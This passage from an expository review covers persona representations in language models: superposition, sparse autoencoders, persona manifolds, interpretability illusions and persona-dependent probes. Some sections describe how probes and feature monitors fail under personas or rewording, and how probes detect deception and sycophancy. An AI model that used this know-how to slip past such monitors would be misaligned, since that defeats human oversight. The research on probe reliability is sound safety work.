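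Models don't seem to need this alignment. When Elhage and colleagues placed random rotations between the hidden state and the layers during training, the extreme values disappeared from the hidden state and the model learned just as well. The Adam optimizer explains why some dimensions stand out, but that doesn't imply that extraversion or honesty should lie along one of them.

### More features than dimensions

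Choosing better axes can't fully solve the problem if a model represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy models of superposition* studies this arrangement, called superposition, in small artificial networks. For example, two dimensions can hold three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart. When only feature A is active, with strength 1, the projection onto A is 1 and the projections onto B and C are −0.5 each. A non-linear function that sets negative values to zero removes this interference. When A and B are both active with strength 1, however, the projection onto each is only 0.5. The scheme works if features are rarely active together, which is plausible for most topics and characters.

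No rotation could give each of those three features its own axis. Sparse autoencoders therefore replace the dimensions with a longer list of features. An encoder turns a hidden state into tens of thousands of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the hidden state by adding up the directions of the few active features. Training adjusts both so that the rebuilt hidden state matches the original as closely as possible.

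Most autoencoders process one token at a time and learn many features for particular words. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, train an autoencoder on the average hidden state over a whole turn of conversation. Details that change from word to word largely cancel in the average, while topic, style and character remain. The autoencoder expands the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen2.5 7B to 32,768 features, about 128 of which are active per turn. It reconstructs turn averages with 9.7 per cent error, compared with 35.5 per cent for an autoencoder trained on single tokens.

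One test reply gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, but the correct answer is 88. The turn-averaged features included one for incorrect answers to such puzzles, while the token-level features identified numbers and digits but not the mistake. The researchers picked their examples by hand to illustrate the contrast, and a language model wrote the feature descriptions. The features also depend on the autoencoder. For an article outline on car safety, the turn-averaged version had features for cars and for regulation, but a hybrid version with the same total number of features had neither.

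The z-score rule works poorly on these features. A feature that is active in only one of 300 baseline texts has a tiny standard deviation, so it can produce the same misleading z-score of 17 as the dimension in the rounding example. Comparing how often a feature is active in each group works better.

Features can also be tested against a persona direction. *Many Are My Names* (2026) steers with individual features and measures how far each pushes the hidden state along an axis from the Assistant to other personas. A feature that already points partly along the axis automatically produces some movement. The researchers estimate this automatic movement from random features with various cosines to the axis, to separate it from any further effect.

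### Persona space may be curved

Using a single persona vector assumes that moving from one character to another means moving in a straight line. *PersonaManifold* argues that personas instead lie on a curved surface. It estimates how many directions a persona can vary in locally by comparing each of about 2,000 personas with its nearest neighbours. The estimates were 20 to 23 directions for Llama 3.1 8B, 17 to 20 for Qwen2.5 7B and 15 to 17 for Mistral 7B.

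These intrinsic dimensions are counted differently from the 4 to 19 components of Lu and colleagues. A circle has one intrinsic dimension, because a point on it can only move forwards or backwards, but containing the circle takes two straight axes. Similarly, *PersonaManifold* reports a space with about 20 intrinsic dimensions that takes 200 to 500 linear components to retain 99 per cent of the variance. Curvature would produce that gap, although noise could account for part of it.

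The better evidence is behavioural. The researchers took triplets of a reference persona, one that behaves similarly and one that behaves very differently, and checked whether the similar one was closer in the hidden states. Guessing would be right half the time. These are the results for Llama:

| Distance | Correct triplets |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 62.1% |
| Straight line, adjusted for how much each direction varies | 64.3% |
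| Along the curved surface | 65.8% |
| Along the curved surface, adjusted | 68.2% |

Accounting for curvature and accounting for unequal variation each improve the measure, and the gains are nearly additive but modest. The best measure was still wrong on almost a third of the triplets, even though the dissimilar persona in every triplet behaved at least three times as differently from the reference as the similar one did.

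If the surface is curved, the midpoint of a straight line between two personas may correspond to no character at all, much as the midpoint of a straight line from London to Tokyo is deep underground. Steering along the surface produced more coherent intermediate characters than steering along the straight line, mainly where the two routes differed most. Where the surface is nearly flat, persona vectors are a close approximation. Lu and colleagues think their assumption of a straight Assistant Axis is probably flawed. The same criticism applies to flagging, because a flagged dimension is also a straight line. Curvature would add a further problem for flagging, since a trait could move different dimensions for different characters.

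### What flagging still offers

Flagging dimensions by z-score takes little compute, but no less than computing a persona vector, since both need only group averages. It needs a few hundred texts and no training, so it does save compute compared with heavier methods. Der and colleagues trained their autoencoder on about 1.6 million conversation turns, which took 1.5 hours on four high-end graphics processors. Zeng and colleagues put a full search over layers and steering strengths at around 10 processor-hours per trait.

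The z-score rule also has a statistical advantage when a trait is concentrated and examples are scarce. With a large baseline but only ten persona texts for the five-dimension trait, the full persona vector picks up noise from all 4,096 dimensions and separates new texts by 4.4 standard deviations. The z-score rule removes that noise, keeps the five dimensions that carry the trait and separates new texts by nearly the full 10, but it would delete every dimension of the evenly spread trait.

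A vector's effect can be concentrated in a few dimensions. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) found that 9 of the 3,072 dimensions of one steering vector in Llama 3.2 3B kept most of its effect, although the signal was also spread redundantly over many others. A random direction would almost never be so concentrated, so such a finding is evidence of how training has arranged the hidden state, and researchers can follow it up by ablating those few dimensions. Because the signal can be redundant, they can also test whether the other dimensions are enough by building a persona vector without the flagged ones and measuring how well it still separates new texts.

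## Whether a flagged dimension keeps its meaning when the persona or topic changes

A high z-score shows that a dimension's values differ between two sets of texts, but researchers still have to work out what the dimension responds to. They usually sort a large collection of texts by their value in that dimension, read the ten or so highest, and name the dimension after whatever those texts have in common. If all ten defend tradition, they call it a "conservative dimension".

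Reading only the texts with the highest values makes a weak dimension look strong. Suppose the values are normally distributed, and 300 conservative statements average 0.8 standard deviations higher than 300 others. This gap is enough to sort only 66 per cent of the statements correctly, but about nine of the ten highest will be conservative, because a modest shift in the mean has a large effect at the far end of the distribution.

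### The BERT illusion

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google, 2021) showed that a dimension's apparent meaning can change greatly from one collection of text to another. The researchers ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, an early Google language model. For each sentence they kept one hidden state from the last layer, which has 768 dimensions (the paper calls them neurons).

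Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences with the highest values in dimension 221 asked what particular songs mean. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the highest-scoring sentences began with a date and described an event. In novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who used only one of these collections would have been confident that the dimension had a clear meaning, but that meaning would have depended on which collection they used.

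To find out how common this was, pairs of readers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They didn't know whether a set contained top-scoring sentences or random ones.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Number of sets | Both readers saw a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest values in one dimension | 25 | 80% |
| Highest values along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| At random | 29 | 14% |

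On average, a dimension showed 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Random directions seemed meaningful as often as single dimensions did, which fits the earlier argument that the axes need not be special. The readers disagreed about another 38 per cent of the random sets, so a single reader would have reported a pattern in about a third of all the random sets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how sentences are arranged in the hidden-state space. Each collection occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences farthest along any direction are therefore often neighbours that resemble one another. A reader then labels the dimension by what those sentences share instead of the property that changes along it.

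Some dimensions had a stable relationship with particular words. The researchers split the sentences into five groups by their value in a dimension and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. In any one collection, 23 to 30 per cent of the pairs of dimension and word passed this test. Only 1.9 per cent passed in all four, so most relationships found in one collection did not hold in all the others, but this is still far more than the one in about 13 million expected by chance. The most stable relationships involved everyday words such as "can", "is" and "are".

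### Automatic labels and activation ranges

Language models now do much of this reading, and the labels they write can be plausible but too broad. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested labels for sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 3 27B. He selected features that were active for both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described a topic, such as "Olympic athletes". If the label is right, the feature should also be active when the sentence is reworded.

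When the English sentence was reworded, the features were inactive in 14.8 per cent of cases at layer 16 and 7.3 per cent at layer 53. In Serbian, the figures were 21.0 and 30.1 per cent. Serbian can be written in two alphabets, so the same sentences could be compared in both. At layer 53, the features were inactive in 25.6 per cent of cases in Latin letters and 34.6 per cent in Cyrillic. A manual check of some of the features that failed found that their labels were mostly accurate for their own top examples, so a user could not have predicted the failures from the labels.

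Karne points out that another feature might have responded in place of the missing one. The information may then still be in the hidden state, but a monitor that tracks a single feature would miss it. The same could happen with a persona dimension flagged only on English statements.

Automatic descriptions of a single neuron can disagree, even within one language. *NeuronScope* (2026), which presents a system for describing neurons that respond to several things, lists two descriptions of the same neuron. One mentions the words "is", "be" and "it", and the other mentions verbs of necessity or obligation.

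What a dimension represents at its highest values may not hold across the rest of its range. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) examined hidden-state dimensions (again called neurons) in Llama 3.2 3B while the model processed news stories. In dimension 1525, stories with values near the average for technology news were about microchips. Stories at the upper end were more about business, such as subscription plans for Wi-Fi, and those at the lower end touched on sport or world affairs. Someone who read only the ten highest-scoring stories might have concluded that the dimension represented business.

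One proposed method gives each topic a range of values on each dimension, within 2.5 standard deviations of the topic's mean, and sets the dimension to zero only when its value falls in that range. Applying this to 30 per cent of the dimensions almost completely removed the model's ability to recognise the target topic. Setting the same dimensions to zero for every text also did so, but it reduced accuracy on the other news topics by 66 points, compared with 48 points when using the ranges.

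The ranges are therefore an improvement, but they are too wide to separate the topics well. If another topic's mean is one standard deviation away and its spread is the same, about 93 per cent of its values also fall within the range.

### Liberal, conservative and "good"

Unlike the studies so far, which changed the text, *Persona Perspectives* keeps the text the same and changes the persona. It tests Llama 3.1 8B under four conditions: the system prompt "Respond as an American liberal Democrat", the conservative Republican equivalent, a helpful-assistant prompt, and no system prompt. Under each condition, it inserts 9,493 common words into short questions, such as what the word brings to mind, and records the hidden state at the last token of the question, three-quarters of the way through the model.

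They also built 33 axes under each prompt. Each axis is the average difference between the hidden states of the two words in ten pairs of opposites. One axis runs from conservative to liberal and another from bad to good, and every word has a position on both.

With no system prompt, a word's position on the liberal-conservative scale was unrelated to its position on the good-bad scale (a correlation of 0.02), and with the assistant prompt the two were only weakly related (0.21). Words towards the liberal end were also towards the good end under the liberal persona (0.75), while under the conservative persona it was words towards the conservative end that were towards the good end (0.79).

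The axes themselves had moved relative to each other. These are the cosine similarities between the liberal end of the political axis and five other ends:

| | Liberal persona | Conservative persona |
|---|---|---|
| Us (versus them) | 0.52 | −0.48 |
| Good | 0.39 | −0.47 |
| Successful | 0.40 | −0.45 |
| Strong | 0.37 | −0.46 |
| Wise | 0.39 | −0.37 |

Without a persona, all five values are between −0.03 and 0.10. The angle between "liberal" and "good" is 67 degrees under one persona and 118 degrees under the other. Most relationships changed much less. For example, "lawyer" stays close to "attorney" under both personas. Of the 33 axes, the political one moved by far the most.

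A researcher could therefore easily mislabel a single dimension. For example, a dimension that rises with approval of any subject would be higher for conservative words when the model plays a conservative, and a researcher who flagged it there would call it a conservative dimension. It would look liberal when the model plays a liberal, and not political at all when the model has no persona. *Persona Perspectives* measures whole directions, so it doesn't show whether any individual dimension behaves this way.

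The changes do not seem specific to one model. The researchers tested seven other models, and the differences between the two personas had an average correlation of 0.84 between any two models. These differences also resembled those between simpler word models trained separately on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and emails (0.64). They affected behaviour too. When the researchers steered along one axis, the active persona's geometry predicted the effect on judgements about another axis better than the opposite persona's geometry did.

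The last token seems to exaggerate the size of the change. When the researchers averaged over all the tokens after the system prompt instead, the differences between personas had nearly the same pattern but were about half as large. The model prepares its reply at the last token, and a conservative's reply about "liberal" will be less friendly than a liberal's.

### What happened to probes trained without a persona

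The same study tested whether such changes matter for monitoring. The researchers trained three kinds of classifier to recognise true statements and morally acceptable actions, using only uncontroversial examples and no system prompt. The truth classifiers were right on 94 to 99 per cent of new uncontroversial statements, and the morality classifiers on about 99 per cent. Adding a political persona hardly affected accuracy, except that one truth classifier's accuracy dropped from 97 to 88 per cent under the conservative persona.

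On controversial subjects, the same classifiers gave results that varied greatly with the persona. For factual claims that liberals tend to endorse, the main truth classifier gave a median probability of "true" of 86 per cent with no persona, 98 per cent under the liberal persona and well under 50 per cent under the conservative one. For actions that conservatives tend to approve of, the median probability of "acceptable" ranged across classifiers from 3 to 21 per cent under the liberal persona and from 67 to 97 per cent under the conservative one.

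Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the classifier is for. The model's own answers shifted in the same direction, so the classifier may be correctly measuring what the current character would endorse. If so, it would be poor at checking facts but reasonably good at predicting what the model is about to say. Its 99 per cent accuracy on uncontroversial statements doesn't show whether it measures truth or the character's views, because liberals and conservatives agree on facts such as a film's release date.

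*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* separates persona from topic more clearly. The researchers paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic and had Gemma 3 27B process compliant replies to both. Their preference probe, trained on the default Assistant, scored the harmful versions 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones. When a prompt gave the model an evil persona, the probe scored the harmful versions 1.15 points higher.

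To check whether the wording of the conversation explained the reversal, they trained a second probe on a separate model that only encodes text. This probe scored harmful requests below harmless ones under both personas. Its scores did reverse in another test, where the prompt told the model to lie, so the probe could pick up such instructions.

On this evidence, the direction fairly consistently represents what the current character favours, but it has no stable association with harm. Its meaning is only partly stable, since the Assistant's probe predicted the evil persona's preferences with a low correlation of 0.24. Assuming that the evil persona wants what the Assistant wants would do worse, with a correlation of −0.15.

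Two other studies had similar results. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* re-extracted vectors for traits such as assertiveness under different personas and found that each trait's vector depends substantially on the persona. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information represented as factual at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end. Generic information mostly kept its status, much as the uncontroversial statements did under political personas.

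### Persona neurons across thirty topics

The topic can matter even when the persona stays the same. *Beyond Static Personas* takes questions on 30 topics, such as technology, money and relationships, and applies NPTI's rule (a 10-point gap in how often a neuron is active) to each topic separately.

Persona neurons were concentrated in the middle layers for every topic. Across eight topics for conscientiousness, the proportion of persona neurons in a given layer differed by at most 2.23 per cent, at layer 16. These figures don't show whether the same neurons were flagged for each topic.

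To test whether flagged dimensions keep their meaning across traits and topics, the researchers listed how often each flagged dimension was active for each trait and topic, with a zero for every other dimension. They then plotted these lists along their main axes of variation. The greatest distance between two topics for the same trait was comparable to the distance between different traits. Similar topics produced similar patterns, so the variation isn't just noise.

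The comparison probably overstates the effect of topic, though, because 30 topics make 435 pairs, and the most distant of them will be unusual. The zeros also add to the distance, since a neuron that is active 40 per cent of the time counts as 0.40 if its gap between the prompts is 10.1 points, but as 0 if the gap is 9.9.

A practical test is whether topic-specific neurons steer the model better. For each new question, the IRIS method gives more weight to neurons from the topics that seem most similar. On the NPTI study's test questions, IRIS scored 9.59 out of 10 for personality, compared with 9.43 for NPTI, which ignores topic. The whole advantage came from openness (9.63 against 8.50). IRIS was worse for agreeableness and conscientiousness and about equal for the other two traits. On a new set of questions covering all 30 topics, IRIS scored higher for every trait, but only by 0.05 to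 0.29 points.

The method also often failed to match the topic. Its top two topics included the right one, as judged by a separate classifier, for only 6.1 per cent of the agreeableness questions in the older test, slightly below the 6.7 per cent expected from guessing, and for 20.6 per cent of the openness questions. The neurons flagged for a trait evidently depend somewhat on the topic, but neurons chosen without regard to topic work nearly as well for steering.

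### Do a few persona components transfer better?

A small number of directions shared by many personas might be more reliable than individual dimensions or ordinary probes, which may pick up quirks of their training texts. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) tested this for deception and sycophancy. They had Llama 3.2 3B play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and a fact checker. They averaged each character's hidden states at layer 14 and found the main axes along which the characters differ. They used ten more characters to find axes for sycophancy.

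The first axis separated harmful characters from harmless ones, with the default Assistant near the harmless group. The researchers then described each reply in ten other datasets by its position on the first three axes instead of by all 3,072 dimensions. They trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on the others.

Probes in these persona coordinates transferred better for most pairs of datasets, with the largest gains where ordinary probes had transferred poorly. Transfer got worse for some pairs where it had already worked well, and some probes trained and tested on the same dataset also got worse. This is expected, since dataset-specific information helps only within that dataset.

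Sycophancy was less uniform than deception. Its five datasets formed two clusters, and ordinary probes transferred well within a cluster but poorly between clusters. Persona coordinates narrowed this gap. Mahadik and Skapars leave open whether the clusters reflect distinct persona states in the model or the way they constructed the axes. Combining axes from deceptive and sycophantic characters also helped probes transfer between the two behaviours.

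It is less clear that personas cause the improvement. The smallest training set had 84 examples, which a probe with 3,072 weights can fit in countless ways, many based on irrelevant details. Reducing the probe's input from 3,072 numbers to three limits this, whether or not the three come from personas. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* supports that interpretation. In Llama 3.1 8B, its probes used a few main axes of variation from ordinary training data, without any personas, and transferred to three new deception datasets almost as well as probes trained on those datasets.

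Mahadik and Skapars compared their axes with ones taken from the datasets and with random ones, but for the separate deception and sycophancy tests they used only one random direction. Some of the test sets are also very small (the smallest has 22 examples), so a few replies could change a result noticeably.

The experiments changed the dataset while the model answered in its ordinary way, so they are better evidence about changes in topic and wording than about changes in persona. No test has yet shown whether the three axes would still identify deception in a model playing a conservative or a villain. Each axis also combines all the dimensions, so its success wouldn't make any single dimension easier to interpret.

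### Naming one dimension: a worked example

The dimension in the earlier z-score example has a baseline mean of 0.10, a standard deviation of 0.20 and a persona mean of 0.75, which gives a z-score of 3.25. Suppose the persona was conservative, the baseline was liberal, and the ten statements that score highest on the dimension resemble "We must defend the values our parents taught us". The obvious name for the dimension is "conservative". The results below are invented to show how a researcher could check that name.

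The researcher first sorts the statements into ten groups by the dimension's value and gives a reader a sample from each, without saying which group it came from. The researcher also includes some random sets, because readers see patterns in those too. The reader might find, for example, that the conservative statements with the lowest values, such as "I vote Republican" and "Lower taxes help everyone", are just as political as those with the highest, but that the highest ones say what people must or should do.

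The next check uses a second dataset from a different source, such as letters to newspapers, and recalculates the mean and standard deviation from the liberal letters. In this dataset, the z-score for conservative letters drops to 0.5, and several of the letters with the highest values on the dimension are from liberals who insist that the government must act. It is also useful to check texts that have nothing to do with politics. Among these, safety instructions have the highest values.

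The next test uses paraphrases that keep the persona but change the wording. For example, "We must defend the values our parents taught us" becomes "Our parents' values are worth keeping". Readers should confirm that the new version is just as conservative. If the dimension responded to conservatism, the mean would stay near 0.75, but it falls to 0.25.

That shows that wording matters, but not which aspect of it, so the researcher has to test rival explanations one at a time. Changing "we" to "people" leaves the mean at 0.74, which rules out first-person style. Gloomy and cheerful versions score about the same, which rules out sentiment. Obligation is the remaining candidate, and testing it requires liberal statements with "must" or "should" in them, such as "We must protect the right to strike". With 300 statements of each kind, the means are:

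| | With "must" or "should" | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Liberal | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Obligation wording adds 0.50 in both rows, and the conservative persona adds 0.15 in both columns. The wording accounts for 2.5 standard deviations of the original z-score of 3.25, and the persona accounts for 0.75. The persona effect is real, at about nine standard errors from zero, but by itself it would sort only about 65 per cent of statements correctly.

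Approval is another possible explanation, given what happened to the word "good", and the researcher can test it by running the same statements under liberal and conservative system prompts. A dimension that responds to approval would be higher on statements from whichever side the model is playing. For dimensions that respond to several personas, such as those shared by all five ethical positions in Llama 3 8B, the table would need a row for each persona.

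The last check is an intervention. The researcher holds the dimension at its baseline mean of 0.10 while the model plays a conservative, and does the same with random dimensions that vary by a similar amount. Suppose the model's political opinions don't change, but it uses "must" and "should" less often than when the random dimensions are held fixed. Suppose also that it uses those words more often when the researcher raises the dimension by 0.65 while it writes recipes. "Obligation wording" is then a much better name than "conservative". If the intervention had changed nothing, the name would still describe the texts that raise the dimension, but there would be no evidence that the model uses the dimension. Either way, the label should specify the model, layer, token position, language and datasets, because the researcher hasn't tested it anywhere else.
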